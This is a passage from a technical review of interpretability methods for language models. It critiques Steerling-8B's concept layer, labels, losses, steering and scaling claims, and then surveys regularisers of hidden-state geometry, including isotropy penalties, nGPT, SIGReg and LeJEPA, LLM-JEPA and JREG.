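3. Mistral names the remaining groups. Merging near-duplicates leaves about 33,600 concepts.
4. A smaller model learns to assign the concepts from 2.3 million of the tagged chunks, then labels all 11 billion chunks of the training corpus.

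The other labels come from fixed lists. About 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only 8 concern topics relevant to AI alignment. The model therefore has few labels made for monitoring dangerous behaviour.

The final labels were less accurate than the original tags. On a scale where 1 means absent, 3 means "moderately present" and 5 means central to the text, Mistral gave the original tags an average of 3.62 and the final labels 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a score of 2 ("weakly present") or higher as a success. People who rated small samples from the earlier steps gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

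The labels are also positive-only. A label means that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but a missing label may only mean that the annotator overlooked it. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account of the design, therefore treats missing labels as unknown. But its loss for training the language model compares the model's prediction with a label of 0 or 1 for every concept, so in practice a missing label counts as "absent". Sparse Concept Anchoring and the feature fence in Phi-3-Mini have the same weakness.

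### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless group of words, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift:

lift = frequency of the word in chunks with the concept / frequency of the word in all chunks

If "tenant" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about tenancy law and 0.002% of all words, its lift is 100.

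Nine people saw only these word lists. They named each concept and rated whether the words formed a recognisable one. The answer was yes in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent in 17%.

Eight people then rated how well several candidate names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. Mistral's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other participants scored 3.50, even though those participants had seen the same words as the raters and Mistral had worked from the tags. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, so the raters did distinguish names that fitted from names that were merely plausible.

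However, the second phase covered only about 0.1% of the library. It tested whether a name fits the texts that carry the label, not whether a variable inside Steerling-8B has the same meaning.

### An exact split

After the last of the 32 transformer layers, the concept layer splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a sum of 33,732 concept directions, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from h. The unknown part, u, is a similar sum for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which acquire whatever meaning is useful during training. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k and u.

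The output layer is linear, so the score of each candidate token splits in the same way:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Take a hidden state with only two dimensions, h = (2, 1), and let the output row for the token "lease" be (1, 0.5). The score of "lease" is 2.5. If one known and one unknown concept are active, the split could look like this:

| Part | Activation × direction | Resulting vector | Contribution to "lease" |
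|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "tenancy law" | 0.8 × (1.5, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.40 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 × (1, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.65 |
| Residual | | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.45 |
| Total | | (2, 1) | 2.50 |

Setting the activation of "tenancy law" to zero lowers the score by exactly 1.4 if we leave the residual unchanged. If we recomputed the residual after the edit, it would grow by (1.2, 0.4) and the score wouldn't change.

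The three parts would add up to h even if the activations were random, because the residual makes up any difference. The layer is therefore not a bottleneck in the sense of Koh and colleagues. Unless someone edits the activations, the finished model's output layer receives the same h as it would without the concept layer. The split is informative only to the extent that training keeps the residual small and ties the known activations to their labels.

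The 2025 design of Ismail and colleagues had no residual. Madsen and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without one. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, levelled off at about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it, so they kept the residual.

The concept layer gives every concept its own learned direction, which saves the analyst from having to search for directions. But 33,732 directions still have to overlap in 4,096 dimensions, so the paper's claim that the layer avoids superposition by construction goes too far. The unknown concepts are more crowded, because the model saves parameters by building all their directions from 256 vectors. By the Welch bound, at least one pair of these directions must have an overlap of 0.06 or more. Overlap doesn't affect the arithmetic of the split, but adding one concept's direction to a hidden state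 can also change the activations of others.

### Why the model fills in masks

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts the originals. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in step by step, beginning with the position where it is most confident. Each position can attend only to positions in its own block and in earlier blocks.

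Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because it gives them a valid way to test how much a word in the prompt matters. They can replace the word with a mask, and the result is a kind of input the model has often seen. An ordinary language model has not learned any such way to represent missing information. Diffusion also predicts several tokens jointly, which suits concepts that span a phrase.

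Their attribution method is less clean than simply swapping the word for the mask, because it averages gradients at points on a straight line between the mask's vector and the word's vector, and the model was trained only on the two ends of that line. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, since Madsen and colleagues also trained small next-token models with it.

### Four losses

The training objective adds three regularisers to the prediction loss, all with a weight of 1.

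The concept loss has to connect activations at single tokens with labels for whole chunks. It first combines the activations p₁, p₂, … of a concept at the masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give P = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Before averaging, the concept contributes −log 0.64 = 0.45 to the loss if the chunk has the label and −log 0.36 = 1.02 if it doesn't.

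One token with a high activation is enough to make this loss low, which is appropriate when nobody knows where in the chunk the concept occurs. But 100 tokens with an activation of 0.01 each also give a fairly high P of 0.63, so the loss alone doesn't train the model to locate a concept.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to equal h minus the directions of the labelled concepts, so that little is left for the residual. The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, so it detects only linear dependence. Both losses update only the network that computes the unknown part, so they can stop that part from copying a labelled concept but don't change how the transformer layers represent that concept.

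Two further measures control what reaches the output layer. Residual dropout randomly removes some of ε during training, which discourages the model from relying on it. Teacher forcing replaces the predicted known part with one computed from the true labels. It resembles the independent training of Koh and colleagues, except that the probability of applying it falls from 1 to 0.5 during training. The probability starts at 1 because the early predictions are unreliable and the prediction loss could train them to carry other information.

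In the small test models, the fit between concepts and their names reached about 3.7 out of 5 when the probability had a minimum of 0.5, but stalled at about 2.6 when it could fall to 0. Letting it fall to 0 did not harm prediction.

### Repairs after pretraining

Pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 21 days on 320 A100 chips. Most measurements looked healthy, but the MMLU score peaked halfway through and then fell by about a quarter. Madsen and colleagues blame the masking schedule, which had raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%. This schedule had done slightly better in a short trial on a small model. The known and unknown parts also became more entangled in the final third of training, which had not happened in the trials.

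The third problem was steering. When Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the hidden states, the text became less fluent, and roughly a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. The model had not been trained with such edits.

A second training phase of 150 billion tokens, called mid-training, addressed these problems. Better data and even masking raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%. The concept layer also became sparse, so that each token's score depends on at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts plus the residual. Residual dropout rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

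Training for steering used about 400 million tokens with token-level labels. It added a concept's direction at the tokens that express the concept, and it used two extra losses. The first, −log of the concept's activation, trains the concept layer to respond. The second, −log of the total probability of the concept's high-lift words, trains the output to express the concept. If the activation is 0.2 and the high-lift words have a total probability of 0.1, the two losses are 1.6 and 2.3.

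Teacher forcing fell to zero during this phase, which prepares the model for normal use, when no labels are available. But it also removes the main protection against leakage, because the prediction loss now always acts on the predicted activations.

### The cost in prediction

Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, and report a small, constant penalty for including it over three orders of magnitude of compute.

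However, the budgets listed for this comparison cover a narrower range. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The models with a concept layer used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, which is a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets, and the comparison includes no ordinary model of that size.

The fitted lines are also not quite parallel. For diffusion models, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11.5% without the concept layer and by about 15% with it. Madsen and colleagues attribute this difference to the library's fixed size, which handicaps the smallest models, so their loss starts too high and falls too fast. This is more plausible than the literal reading of the lines, that the layer eventually improves prediction. The results therefore show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't establish how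 large the penalty is at the size of Steerling-8B.

A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a large extrapolation, although it means perplexity was 12% higher than predicted.

Steerling-8B scored higher on benchmarks than two models of similar size but well below a third. It averaged 51.6% on seven tests, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 49.3% for DeepSeek 7B and 61.8% for LLaDA 8B. Madsen and colleagues estimate that each of the other three used about twice as much compute. LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a masked diffusion model. After both models had been tuned to follow instructions, LLaDA led by 21 points on a different set of six tests. The concept layer is not necessarily the cause, since the two models also differ in their data and Steerling-8B's masking schedule had hurt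 its performance.

### Measuring interpretability at scale

Madsen and colleagues track four metrics. Instruction tuning, the last stage of training, changed one of them for the worse.

| Metric | What it measures | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in predicting the labels | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap of known and unknown parts | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
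| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the score from known and unknown concepts together | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | Fit between a concept's name and the tokens its direction promotes | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model predicts concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In a test of the Atlas annotator, held-out chunks received about eight labels each. If that is typical, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% on held-out text, which is better evidence. It means a concept with a label gets a higher score than one without 96.2% of the time. The labels in this test are still machine-generated,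 so the figure measures agreement with Atlas.

All four metrics improved with compute in the small models, which contradicts the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and data with the formula

metric = e ± (A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ)

where P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and e the value the metric approaches with scale. More parameters mainly improved the concept and independence losses, and more data mainly improved alignment. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore can't get the best value of every metric at once.

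The forecasts for Steerling-8B were close for concept loss, contribution and alignment. Madsen and colleagues say that the independence loss was better than predicted, but this depends on which fit is used. The mid-trained model's loss was 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted by a fit that used only total compute. The fit with separate terms for parameters and data, which explained the small models better, predicted 0.62, so by that fit the result was worse than expected. The instruction-tuned model's loss was 2.86, worse than either prediction.

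### Steering and text quality

Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onward. They tested this on 72 random concepts, using Mistral to rate each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. They combined the two average ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

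| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering makes the text express the concept more strongly than prompting does, but the text is much worse. After mid-training, steering only matches the combined score that simple prompting achieved with the pretrained model, and prompting may also have improved during mid-training.

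The dedicated steering phases mainly improved quality. In a shorter trial, ordinary mid-training alone raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.21. Adding the steering phases raised it only to 1.24, but improved quality from 0.99 to 1.14 with little change on the other benchmarks.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts per concept. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The concept score rose less than it did for the pretrained model in the first test, and quality fell more, by 0.26 points compared with 0.14. If both tests used the same scale, the average steered text scored below the level for a weak expression of the concept.

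Removing a concept by subtracting its contribution lowers the scores of words that its direction promotes, but also raises the scores of words that it opposes. Suppose the direction for "academic publishing" adds 0.5 to the score of "publisher" and −0.4 to that of "breakpoints". Subtracting twice the direction lowers "publisher" by 1 and raises "breakpoints" by 0.8. Madsen and colleagues saw unrelated words such as "breakpoints" rise, so they now subtract only the positive contributions. They combine this with a negative push on the hidden states.

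This keeps the model from using a concept's typical words. The earlier layers may still use the concept, and the model could still act on it using different words.

### What the split leaves open

The exact split covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that "tenancy law" added 1.4 to the score of "lease", but not how 32 layers detected that the text was about tenancy law, or what else they computed. The scores of an ordinary transformer also split exactly, into contributions from its blocks, but in Steerling-8B some of the parts have names.

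Ismail and colleagues extend the explanation back to the prompt by estimating which words raised a concept's activation. This links the network's input to its output but leaves out the steps in between. The exact formula also doesn't cover steering, because steering edits begin in earlier layers and pass through nonlinear ones. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that Steerling-8B is "not a fully transparent model".

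A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. Strictly, the concepts do have an effect, because every active concept adds a known amount to the scores. The objection is more plausible for the earlier layers, which could compute an answer on one basis while the concept layer activates whatever labels usually go with such a text.

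Even at the last step, a concept contribution of 0.88 doesn't mean that named concepts explain 88% of a prediction. The metric adds known and unknown concepts together:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the "lease" example, the metric is (1.4 + 0.65)/2.5 = 0.82, although the named concept supplies only 0.56 of the score. The metric can be more misleading when contributions have opposite signs. If the known part contributes 10, the unknown part −9 and the residual 1.5, the total is still 2.5 and the metric is 0.93, yet the residual is 60% of the final score. Contributions that are equal for every token also count towards the metric, although they don't change any probability.

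Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model, which had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is more convincing evidence that the residual matters little in those tasks. But the test doesn't separate the contribution of the known part from that of the unknown part, which is explicitly trained to reconstruct whatever the labels miss. Removing the unknown part as well would show how well the model performs with the named concepts alone.

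People can still try to name the unknown concepts after training, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. But the meanings of these concepts come from analysing a finished model, which labelled pretraining was supposed to avoid.

The known concepts have names from the start, but their variables may encode more than the names suggest. Concept alignment checks which tokens a direction promotes, and the concept loss checks whether the activation agrees with the label. Neither would detect hidden information like the gender in the team-sports score of the hiring example. The probing gap of Ismail and colleagues comes closer, but it tests for concept information in the residual rather than extra information in the concept variables. It is positive when probes detect a concept better in the concept representations than in the residual.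 Accuracies of 97% and 90%, for example, would give a positive gap even though the residual still contained most of the information.

The evaluation also relies heavily on one language model. Mistral Small wrote the tags, filtered and named the concepts, and judged concept alignment and steering. If it makes the same error about a concept across these tasks, several of the scores could be high despite the error. The human study reduces this risk for the names of a few dozen concepts, but not for the variables inside Steerling-8B.

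Outside researchers can test the released model for leakage by checking whether a concept's activation predicts the next token better than the concept's label does. Finding the cause would be harder, because the Guide Labs software package runs Steerling-8B but contains no training code. To compare the model with a version that kept teacher forcing until the end of training, researchers would first have to rebuild the training pipeline.

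## Regularising the geometry of all hidden states

A penalty on the overall shape of the hidden states depends only on where the vectors lie relative to one another, so it doesn't require concept labels, which Steerling-8B needed for its whole pretraining corpus. One example is the separation penalty in Sparse Concept Anchoring, which pushes near-duplicate vectors apart. Researchers designed most other penalties of this kind to make models train faster or perform better, and rarely tested whether the resulting hidden states were easier to interpret.

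### Isotropy and effective rank

Hidden states are isotropic if they vary equally in every direction. To measure this, we can collect many hidden states, subtract their average and find the perpendicular axes along which they vary without correlation. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the variances along these axes, then

effective rank = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

For variances of 4, 1, 1 and 0, the effective rank is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The hidden states vary in three dimensions, but one dominates, so they behave as if they filled about two. Four equal variances would give the maximum of 4. This formula is also called the participation ratio. Another common version uses the entropy of the variances and gives 2.38 for the same numbers, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

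Effective rank ignores the average of the points, which can matter a lot. The points (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) vary equally in both dimensions and have an effective rank of 2. But all four lie within 6 degrees of the first axis, so by cosine similarity they are almost identical.

### From penalising the cone to encouraging it

Much like these four points, the embeddings of early language models pointed in similar directions, as if in a narrow cone. Researchers treated this as a defect that wasted most of the space, and some tried to improve performance by adding a penalty on the average cosine similarity between embeddings to the training loss.

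*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) argues that earlier work relied on flawed measures of isotropy. A better measure, IsoScore, was unsuitable as a penalty because it is not differentiable and is unstable on small samples. Small samples are a problem for any such measure. A batch of 32 hidden states can vary in at most 31 dimensions around its average, so in a 768-dimensional model it will look anisotropic even if the model's hidden states as a whole are not.

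Rudman and Eickhoff developed a stable, differentiable version of the isotropy measure and added it to the training loss, with a coefficient that can raise or lower isotropy. Across three language models and nine fine-tuning tasks, reducing isotropy tended to improve performance. One possible reason is that a task such as sorting reviews into positive and negative needs only a few directions, and variation in the others is mostly noise. Better task performance doesn't show whether the remaining directions correspond to concepts that people can name.

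### Hidden states on a sphere

nGPT, the architecture that Fraser simplified for the colour equations, uses a hard constraint instead of a penalty. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, rescale every hidden state to length 1, along with the vectors that make up the weight matrices. The attention block then updates the hidden state h by

h_new = Norm(h + α(a − h))

where a is the block's output, Norm rescales a vector to length 1 and α is a learned step size. With h = (1, 0), a = (0, 1) and α = 0.1, the sum is (0.9, 0.1), which becomes (0.994, 0.110) after rescaling. The block has rotated the hidden state by about 6 degrees. The feed-forward block works the same way.

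The aim is faster and more stable training. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, explain why normalisation might help. If each block of an ordinary transformer adds an independent vector of length 1, the residual stream has a length of about 10 after 100 blocks. Adding another vector of length 1 then hardly changes its direction, so later blocks have to produce larger outputs to have any effect. nGPT avoids this problem because the length of its residual stream can't grow.

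The output layer needs a correction because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 always lies between −1 and 1. With gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, even the best possible scores, 1 for the right token and −1 for all others, would give the right token a probability of less than 0.004%. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's score by a learned factor.

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues reported that nGPT needs 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than an ordinary transformer to reach the same accuracy, depending on sequence length. Later gains were smaller. Franke and colleagues built an approximate version that replaces most of the rescaling with constant factors. It performed at least as well as nGPT and converged 40% faster than a baseline that already normalised queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products set the attention weights.

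Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, tested the idea in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest nGPT model matched the ordinary model's validation loss after about half as many tokens, with an overhead of about 6%. After the full trillion tokens, its loss was 1.175, compared with 1.211 for the ordinary model. But the two models also had different optimisers and learning-rate schedules. Within nGPT, one change to the optimiser reduced the number of tokens needed by 15–20%, so the sphere can't account for the whole improvement.

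All of this evidence concerns training speed and prediction, so it doesn't show that hidden states on a sphere are easier to interpret. Their fixed length is convenient for methods that measure a concept by an angle, such as Sparse Concept Anchoring, but they could still all lie in one small patch of the sphere.

### SIGReg step by step

SIGReg, short for Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization, does try to spread them out. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, developed it for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns by predicting the embedding of one view of something from the embedding of another, for example two crops of the same photograph. The network could make this trivially easy by giving every input the same embedding, which is called collapse. SIGReg discourages collapse by pushing the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with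 a variance of 1 in every direction. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. Draw random directions of length 1. The published code uses 256 by default.
2. Take the dot product of every embedding in the batch with each direction u. This reduces the embeddings to a list of single numbers, p₁ to p_N, for each direction.
3. Compare each list with the standard normal distribution, using the Epps–Pulley test described below.
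4. Average the test results over all directions and add this average, with a weight, to the training loss.

The Epps–Pulley test uses the characteristic function, φ(t), which is the average of e^(itp) over the numbers in the list. For the standard normal distribution it should be e^(−t²/2), so the test computes

T = N × ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt

where the weight w(t) shrinks as t moves away from zero. If every embedding is zero, φ(t) is always 1, whereas the target at t = 1 is 0.61. The test also detects subtler problems. Suppose half of the numbers are 1 and half are −1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, exactly as they should be. But φ(t) is then cos t, which is −0.42 at t = 2, while the target is 0.14.

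One-dimensional tests are enough because, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are. This follows because a distribution of vectors z is completely determined by its characteristic function, which gives the average of e^(is·z) for every vector s. Any s can be written as t times a unit vector u, so s · z = t(u · z), and the average at s is the φ(t) that step 3 computes for direction u. If φ(t) matches the target for every u and t, the whole distribution must match too.

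The number of directions is limited, and a few fixed ones can miss a problem. For example, Balestriero and LeCun constructed an X-shaped cloud of points whose horizontal and vertical projections are both normal, so only slanted directions reveal the X. Drawing new directions at every step mostly solves this. In their experiments, as few as 16 fresh directions worked better than thousands of fixed ones. *ATMA* (2026) adds SIGReg to the loss of a language model with a weight of 0.01. It also describes a "weak" version that needs less computation because it checks only variances and correlations. The X would pass that check, because its two coordinates are uncorrelated and have the right variance.

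SIGReg constrains the whole batch, whereas the penalty in a variational autoencoder pulls the distribution for each input towards a Gaussian.

### Whether embeddings should be isotropic

Balestriero and LeCun justify the Gaussian target by asking which embeddings would be best if their later uses were unknown. Suppose someone fits a linear probe to embeddings whose total variance is 6. The uncertainty in the probe's coefficients is proportional to 1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + …, where s₁, s₂, … are the variances along each axis. This sum is 2.25 for variances of 4, 1 and 1, but 1.5 for three variances of 2.

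This calculation is less persuasive than it looks, because stretching or shrinking an axis doesn't change the predictions of a probe with no penalty on its coefficients. The coefficients adjust to compensate. The other results are more relevant. If the coefficients are penalised, uneven variances make the probe worse for at least one possible task. For two kinds of nonlinear predictor, including one that averages the labels of nearby examples, an isotropic Gaussian minimises the systematic error.

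LeJEPA combines SIGReg with embedding prediction. Its practical aim was to train stably without the usual tricks for preventing collapse. Training was stable with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and a linear probe on one of the large models classified 79% of ImageNet photographs correctly. These results are good, but they cover only images and accuracy.

In November 2026, Das and Chaudhari disputed both the method and its target in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They generated batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined each batch to 48 of those dimensions, and then adjusted the embeddings to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted every batch as isotropic. It also accepted 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions.

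More directions don't help, but larger batches do. In a batch confined to r of d dimensions, the variance differs from one random direction to another. Das and Chaudhari show that the size of these differences, itself measured as a variance, is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

which is 0.010 for d = 64 and r = 48. Even a truly isotropic batch of N embeddings shows differences of about 2/N through chance, or 0.008 for N = 256. The two are too close to tell apart. With a batch of 1,024, chance accounts for only 0.002, and SIGReg rejected the confined batches. The embeddings of trained LeJEPA models were also far from isotropic, with an effective rank much lower than the number of dimensions throughout training.

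They argue from the prediction loss that the features should not be isotropic. For an image whose embeddings have length ρ, this loss is proportional to ρ²D, where D measures how much the directions of its different views disagree. Suppose one image is clear (D = 0.1), another is ambiguous (D = 0.4), and the available lengths are 1 and 2. If the clear image gets the longer embedding, the total of ρ²D is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, while the opposite choice gives 1.7. Training therefore favours short embeddings for ambiguous images. These images tend to lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent, so the two parts of the LeJEPA loss conflict.

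Experiments on a 100-class version of ImageNet support this. A model trained with SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy, while one trained with separate penalties on length, direction and any dependence between them reached 80.0%. Dropping the dependence penalty raised accuracy to 81.0%, and a refined version called PolarReg reached 82.4%.

The paper's title overstates this evidence, though. PolarReg still pushes the directions to be uniform over the sphere, and Das and Chaudhari prove that if it succeeds, the embeddings have nearly equal variance along every axis, which makes them nearly isotropic in the sense defined above. The experiments count only against the full Gaussian target, in which length and direction are independent. Das and Chaudhari also note that real tasks, unlike the worst case that Balestriero and LeCun considered, can benefit from uneven variances, which agrees with what Rudman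 and Eickhoff found in language models.

The length of a PolarReg embedding can serve as a measure of confidence. A probe was 76.7% accurate on all test images but 91.8% accurate on the 10% with the longest embeddings. This is a small gain in legibility, and it would not be possible in nGPT, where all embeddings have the same length.

An isotropic Gaussian might even make concepts harder to find. It is the same after any rotation, so if hidden states followed it exactly, every direction would have the same statistics. A linear probe trained with labels could still find "legal text", but an unlabelled method that looks for rarely active directions couldn't tell which ones were features. Neither paper tests whether this happens.

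### What happens with text

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, added embedding prediction to the ordinary loss of language models. Their method needs pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as a description of a search pattern and the code for it:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × distance(predicted embedding of the code, actual embedding of the code)

The embedding of a text is the final-layer hidden state of its last token. To get the prediction, the model processes up to four special tokens appended to the description. The loss uses a distance based on cosine similarity. Because each embedding is a single hidden state, the loss directly constrains only one hidden state per text and affects the others through the weights they share.

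The aim was better performance, and some gains were large. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write search patterns, accuracy rose from 51.95% to 71.10%. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on the same dataset, accuracy rose from 54.38% to 60.59%, averaged over five seeds, although this test accepted any output that began with the correct pattern. They tried 20 settings of the extra loss but only four learning rates for the baseline, so the comparison somewhat favours their method. The method also slows training because it needs an extra pass through the model.

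The additional loss made the differences between the embeddings of descriptions and code much smaller and confined them to a narrower subspace, while the next-token loss stayed about the same. But the only benefit Huang and colleagues demonstrate is accuracy on the task. They don't test whether the new geometry makes concepts easier to find or control. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) argue in *ER-JEPA* that close agreement between the embeddings doesn't guarantee accurate, stable predictions. They outperformed LLM-JEPA on four datasets by also training on stored examples from earlier batches.

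Few texts come in such pairs, but a later regulariser does not need them, as *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) explains. In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero assume that the hidden states of successive tokens follow a smooth path that is nearly straight over short stretches. The goal here is to learn more from the same amount of data.

Embedding prediction can't replace the next-token loss, though. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) cites a test in which the LLM-JEPA team removed the next-token loss. Accuracy on the search patterns was 57.29% with the next-token loss alone, 70.42% with both losses and 0% with embedding prediction alone.

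Dinh and Vo argue that text is harder to predict this way than images because a gap in a sentence often has several good completions. For example, "umbrella" and "coat" might be equally likely to complete "It was raining, so she took her ___". If their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is (0.5, 0.5), which corresponds to neither word and has an error of 0.5 whichever word is correct. The network can reduce this error to zero by giving both words the same embedding, but the embeddings then no longer distinguish them. A next-token loss avoids the problem because the model can give each word a probability of 50%.

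Preventing collapse doesn't solve this. The total variance of the embeddings has two parts:

total variance = variance between contexts + average variance within a context

SIGReg constrains only the total variance of the embeddings. If the total is 1 in every direction, SIGReg would allow 0.99 of it to be unrelated to the context. The embeddings would then fill the space evenly but be almost impossible to predict from the surrounding text. The proof shows that SIGReg allows this outcome, not that training would produce it.

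Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained text encoders on 3 million sentences and used the frozen embeddings to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Pure embedding prediction scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. Two methods that explicitly keep the embeddings spread out, VICReg and Barlow Twins, reached 59–64%, while BERT, which predicts missing words, reached 81.9%. VICReg and Barlow Twins were nearly useless for finding relevant documents. Spreading the embeddings out therefore helped, but much less than predicting words did.

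The same paper shows that effective rank can be a poor indicator of an encoder's quality. Using the entropy formula, Dinh and Vo measured an effective rank of about 4.7 for a text encoder shortly before it collapsed, and 4.7 to 4.85 for an image encoder that was training well. Both encoders had over 1,000 dimensions.

An ordinary language model's hidden states are less likely to collapse, because the model couldn't predict different words from identical states. SIGReg's main benefit for images, preventing collapse, is therefore less relevant to language models.

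### Penalising large jumps in the last layer

A regulariser can also act on how hidden states change from layer to layer. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, noticed that the middle layers of many open models barely change a hidden state's direction, while the last layer often changes it a lot. They measure the change at layer k by

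Ψ_k = (1 − cosine similarity of the hidden states before and after layer k) / 2

In their ordinary model with 3.4 billion parameters, Ψ was 0.013 (an angle of about 13 degrees) at layer 27 and 0.076 (about 32 degrees) at layer 30, the last layer. This jump grows during training. In the open model Pythia 12B, the difference between the last two layers was nine times larger at the end of training than a fifth of the way through.

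Shibata and colleagues suspected that the middle layers could share some of the last layer's work. Their regulariser, JREG, adds a weighted sum of Ψ over all layers to the loss, because penalising only the last layer would move the jump to the layer before it. Most of the weight is on the last few layers. In the setting used for the largest model, the last layer gets 63% and the one before it 23%.

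They trained each model on 100 billion tokens and compared average scores on nine tasks:

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Best JREG setting | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 47.5 | 48.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 55.8 | 56.2 | 0.4 |
| 3.4 billion | 60.2 | 60.8 | 0.6 |

JREG eliminated the jump at all three sizes. In the largest model, the angle at the last layer fell from about 32 to 5 degrees, and most of the first 26 layers changed the hidden state slightly more than they did without JREG. GPT-4 also rated this model's answers higher after instruction tuning, at 4.67 compared with 4.28 for the ordinary model. The gains on the nine tasks are small, however, and the largest model got worse on three of them.

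JREG is meant to improve performance, and Shibata and colleagues don't claim that it makes the model easier to interpret. It might still help researchers who apply the output layer to earlier hidden states to see how a prediction develops. If the last few layers hardly rotate the hidden state, these early readings should be closer to the final prediction. Comparing the readings in the JREG and ordinary models would take little compute. Even if the JREG readings were closer, JREG would only make predictions visible earlier, without separating the concepts behind them.

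## Variational latent spaces for text

A variational autoencoder compresses each text into one small latent vector and pushes the distribution of these vectors towards a simple shape. If nearby vectors represent similar texts, we can edit a text by changing its vector.

### Reconstruction and divergence

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), builds on Optimus, which joins two transformers. The encoder, BERT, reads a sentence and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 32 or 768 latent dimensions. The model draws a random vector z from the Gaussian with these means and variances, and the decoder, GPT-2, is trained to reproduce the sentence from z. Learned weights turn z into an extra key and value for every attention head, so each position can attend to z the same way it attends to earlier words.

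The loss has two terms:

loss = average of −log p(sentence | z) + β × KL(encoder's Gaussian ‖ prior)

The first term is low when the decoder can reconstruct the sentence. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's Gaussian is from a fixed prior, usually with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. For one dimension with mean μ and variance σ², it is

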